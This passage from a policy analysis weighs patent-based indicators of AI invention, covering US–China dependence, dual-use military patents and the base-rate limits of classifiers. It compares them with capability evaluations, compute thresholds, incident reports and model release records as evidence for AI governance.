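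A funding body can use the generality index to compare AI with other candidates for subsidy, such as wireless communication or batteries. The index has no threshold above which a technology deserves a subsidy, but a funding body does not need one to choose between candidates.

The most serious objection is that applicants can game patent counts. If a ministry pays for AI patents, a company can split one invention into several applications or add "machine learning" to a claim. Critics of China's patent boom argue that subsidies and official targets have filled the record with inventions of little value. Fang and colleagues partly answer this criticism by finding that share prices in both countries imply AI patents are worth more than other patents, which is hard to explain if companies file them only to collect subsidies. But the method works only for listed companies, while much of the criticism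 concerns universities and state-owned enterprises. A ministry can reduce the problem by using patents to choose which fields to support, but not to decide how much each applicant gets.

Patents are a poor guide to skills policy, because firms that buy AI need trained staff long before they invent anything. Job postings show demand for skills sooner and more directly.

Competition authorities should also be careful with figures on patent concentration. Fang and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of owners held a rising share of American AI patents, which peaked at just over 50 percent in the mid-2010s. The share of the ten largest owners slipped after about 2016. The two trends can differ because the top 1 percent grows with the number of owners. It contains ten organisations when 1,000 hold AI patents and fifty when 5,000 do, so its share could rise even if no company had gained on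 its rivals. Neither figure covers chips, computing centres or customers, where market power in AI is more likely to lie.

### Following AI between the United States and China

Governments that restrict technology exports want to know how much each country depends on the other's inventions. Fang and colleagues measured this with an index for each year. For Chinese AI patents it is

p = (citations to US patents / US patents available) / (citations to Chinese patents / Chinese patents available)

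Suppose Chinese AI patents make 3,000 citations to a stock of 8 million American patents and 6,000 to a stock of 4 million Chinese ones. Then p is 0.000375/0.0015, or 0.25, so Chinese AI patents cite the average American patent a quarter as often as the average Chinese one. A value of 1 would mean that nationality made no difference to how often they cite a patent.

The index has risen since about 2005 in both directions, for AI and for other technologies. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. The imbalance is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data and smaller in hardware. Fang and colleagues find little evidence of technological decoupling and conclude that Chinese inventors rely on American work more than American inventors rely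 on Chinese work.

Subsidised patents make the conclusion about decoupling less secure. If China's stock doubles to 8 million because firms file patents that nobody cites, the Chinese index in the example doubles to 0.5, even though Chinese inventors cite the same patents as before. Those filings would halve the American index, because there would be twice as many Chinese patents to cite but no more citations to them. The American index has risen anyway, so it is the better evidence that the two countries' inventors are becoming more connected.

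Han and colleagues (2024) earlier found that links between the two countries strengthened in the early 2000s and then weakened. Fang and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered many mature industries, where trade disputes may have done more damage. But their own figures for technologies outside AI also rise, so the choice of industries cannot fully explain the difference. The finding that the two countries have not decoupled is provisional until someone reconciles the two studies.

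The evidence is also out of date for current policy. The data end with patents granted in 2023, and most of their owners applied before October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Even newer data would measure dependence on published ideas, not access to chips. A Chinese laboratory could cite American patents as often as ever and still be unable to buy the chips it wants.

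Patents are better at showing where in each country AI invention takes place. Fang and colleagues picked the ten places in each country with the most AI patents in the first five years of their data, and tracked the share of new AI patents from everywhere else. In the United States this share grew from 28 percent in 1981 to 48 percent in 2010 and has hardly changed since. In China it roughly doubled, from about 13 to 26 percent, and was still rising at the end of the data. Some of the rise is automatic, because places chosen for their early lead tend to lose ground later. AI patents remain more clustered than other patents in both countries. The study places each patent at its owner's address, which may be a head office far from the laboratory.

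The same records show what each country is concentrating on. China's patents in computer vision have climbed steeply since 2022, while America's have stayed fairly level. This could interest a foreign ministry because computer vision is important for surveillance and self-driving vehicles, but the ministry would need other evidence to tell whether the Chinese patents concern cameras in factories or in streets.

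### Military and dual-use inventions

*The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) examined patents owned by organisations that serve the defence sector and found no significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread, after allowing for other influences. Researchers on defence industries had long believed, mostly from case studies, that military inventions seldom reach civilian industry, because secrecy rules and export controls restrict information, military products cost more than civilian buyers will pay, and few companies enter or leave the business. Schmid also found that patents owned by government agencies spread as readily as those owned by firms, and that patents from organisations with more patenting experience spread further.

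Officials therefore can't assume that a defence contractor's published invention will stay in the defence sector. But the data leave out secret patents, so the study covers the military technology least affected by secrecy.

For AI, the more pressing question is how civilian technology reaches armies. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) built networks of European and German patent citations and found little movement of AI between the civilian and defence sectors in either direction. The first author is Stefka Schmid, not Jon Schmid. The result may reflect what armies patent more than what they use, since an army that adapts a civilian vision model for its drones doesn't need to file a patent.

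Patents are more useful for identifying the companies involved. *Patents and Dual-use Technology* (Acosta, Coronado and colleagues, 2018) studied the patents of the world's largest defence companies and found more dual-use work per employee in European firms than in American ones. It suggests that such results could help governments that want more dual-use technology choose which firms to approach. Governments could also use them to identify relevant firms if they wanted less of this technology to leave the country.

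Officials base export control lists on technical specifications, such as a chip's performance, rather than on patent indicators, and American export rules exempt technology that a published patent already describes. Patents could help earlier, when officials are deciding which components to add to the list and which manufacturers to consult. Companies that expect such attention can partly avoid it, for instance by describing a drone part as farm equipment or by keeping the technology secret instead of patenting it. No particular number of citations or filings justifies restricting an export, so the decision still depends on engineers who know what the component can do.

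### Searching for a hundred patents in a million

Early warning of dangerous capabilities is the hardest use of these indicators. Patents are published too late to warn of capabilities that spread as software, and a criminal group that downloads a model doesn't file patents.

In this invented example, an agency searches a million patents, 100 of which are relevant to one dangerous capability. Its classifier finds 91 percent of the relevant patents, about the rate that Fang and colleagues report for AI patents. It wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest, a slightly lower rate than their test results imply. The agency gets back 91 relevant patents and about 5,000 irrelevant ones, so under 2 percent of its list is relevant.

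If an expert needs half an hour for each patent, reviewing the list will take about 2,500 hours, which is well over a year's work for one person. For half the list to be relevant, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than one in about 11,000 patents.

The same classifier would work very well for a ministry that wanted to count AI patents for industrial policy. If 200,000 of the million patents were AI patents, it would find 182,000 of them and wrongly add 4,000 others, so about 98 percent of its list would be correct. It works badly for early warning because dangerous inventions are rare.

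Watching the trend instead of reading every patent does not avoid the problem. If the number of relevant patents doubled to 200, the list would grow from about 5,090 to about 5,180. Ordinary 5 percent growth in patenting would add about 250 false alarms and hide that change.

A second classifier could help, but only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but its errors were unrelated, it would leave 83 relevant patents and about 25 irrelevant ones. If it repeated half of the first classifier's false alarms, perhaps because the same engineers had labelled the examples for both, about 2,500 irrelevant patents would remain.

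Real performance would probably be worse still, because a classifier needs examples to learn from. Fang and colleagues had 128 labelled patents for evolutionary computation, only 25 of them positive, and their classifier failed. An agency looking for a new kind of danger might not have 25 examples. Experts who disagree about what is dangerous would also label the same patent differently.

### Evaluations, compute thresholds, incidents and releases

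Governments have faster sources for dangerous capabilities. All of them have gaps.

| Evidence | When it arrives | What it misses | Level that triggers action | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 18 months after filing | secret methods, and users who invent nothing | none | by not filing |
| Capability evaluations | days or weeks after testers get the model | models that testers cannot reach | limits in developers' safety frameworks | by withholding a model or the evidence |
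| Compute thresholds | before training, if the developer declares its plans | capable models with cheap training | a fixed number of operations | by training just under the line |
| Incident reports | days after a developer discovers an incident | harm that nobody traces to AI | the legal definition of a serious incident | by not looking for incidents |
| Release records | the same day | private and stolen models | none | by delaying a release |

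An evaluation directly tests what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, so a test result can lead directly to a decision about release in a way that no patent indicator can.

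However, the tests are becoming less precise as models improve. METR measures how long a task takes a human expert and reports the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. A government that had decided to act at 24 hours could not have determined from this result whether the model had reached that threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

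Trends are more reliable than individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time for task length changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error about as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide each model's score by 2.3. The estimates are therefore good for forecasting but a weak basis for a legal trigger.

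Outside testers also depend on the developer's cooperation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to trust its judgment of material they cannot see.

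Laws often rely on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, because a developer knows it before anyone can test the result. The European Union's AI law, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes why it is hard to set such a threshold. A broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, and a narrow one misses risky models.

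A disclosure from Anthropic suggests that California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead.

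Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold, such as from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, would offset about 15 months of progress. The estimate is very uncertain, but any steady improvement in training methods will make a fixed threshold obsolete.

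Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the lower threshold would burden small developers and help rich ones. Sacks put it at about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models. Kaplan's statement, published four days later, implies that some leading models are at less than ten times the proposed threshold, or even below it.

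The disclosure also matters for treaties. Some proposed international agreements would let training methods circulate freely and rely on inspectors to monitor the large computing centres that could use them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that this approach becomes unsafe if frontier models need so little compute that smaller, unmonitored centres could train them. A reply points out that the strongest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since Anthropic said only that most had not.

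Researchers have looked for a better measure than compute, and one candidate is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and pause at each one until their ability to monitor AI catches up. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response, but sees drawbacks in using loss to set limits. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks for rewards. Moonshot traced part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to that stage, so a limit on loss alone could miss such abilities.

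Incident reports record harm or near-harm that has already happened, so they come late but are hard to dismiss. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public will see only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

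These reports cover only what developers notice, and nobody has to report incidents involving an open-weight model that someone else runs on their own computer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, supports California's approach as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules. It warns that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports.

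Records of model releases are the simplest source. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* comes with a table of each model's release date, developer, country and capability score, and whether outsiders can access it. Such a table lets an official see within a day that a strong model has become public. The score measures general ability, so someone still has to test separately for hacking or biology capabilities.

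### Patents as a slow background signal

Evaluations, release records and incident reports are better evidence than patents for urgent questions. Patents are most useful for less urgent ones, and anyone can read them without permission. Developers cannot take back a published patent application, though they can withhold a model from testers or redact parts of a review. Patent records also go back decades and cover thousands of companies that no AI regulator has ever contacted, including makers of motors, cameras and laboratory machines.

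Equipment makers matter when a capability depends on equipment that takes years to build. Over the same period, officials must decide which experts to hire, which manufacturers to get to know and which capabilities to develop tests for. A mistake at this stage wastes some staff time, whereas banning a product on the same evidence could ruin a harmless company.

Changes in patent vocabulary may give a signal sooner than citations. In *Technological Emergence and Military Technology Innovation* (2023), Jon Schmid extracted about 300,000 technical terms from military patents granted between 1980 and 2019 and used an algorithm to find those whose use rose suddenly. New terms emerged especially fast from 1996 to 2008. The method needs no citations, so an analyst could run it on applications as soon as they become public. But the study was published 15 years after that period ended. It is harder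 to know whether the algorithm can identify an important term while it is still rare, without also picking out passing fashions.

A combined monitoring system would draw on sources that update at different speeds. Release records would show a new model the day it became available, and testers would then check it for specific dangerous abilities. Incident reports would show which abilities people had begun to misuse. Developers' internal figures would cover models that are not yet public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three such figures: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

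Each year, the system would count published patent applications that combine machine learning with a few kinds of equipment, such as unmanned aircraft and laboratory automation. Analysts would choose the patent classes in advance, count each patent family once, and report the result with and without the largest owner's applications. They would also list newly common terms and the companies and places behind the growth. This approach avoids the rare-patent problem because analysts would be measuring investment in a field, not trying to spot dangerous inventions in it.

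Suppose that over two years, patent applications combining machine learning with laboratory automation rise from 200 to 500, while all laboratory-automation applications rise from 4,000 to 5,000, so that the combination's share grows from 5 to 10 percent. That increase would justify testing whether current open models can operate such equipment for an untrained person, and asking manufacturers how they check their customers. The tests would take weeks, and any restriction would depend on their results rather than on the patent count.

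Officials could test whether the patent indicators are worth using by trying them on old records. They could search documents that were public by the end of 2015 for fast-growing combinations of small aircraft, cameras and image recognition, and see whether these would have pointed to the cheap armed drones that armies later used in large numbers. They would also need to count the combinations that grew just as fast but came to nothing, because each would have taken up experts' time.
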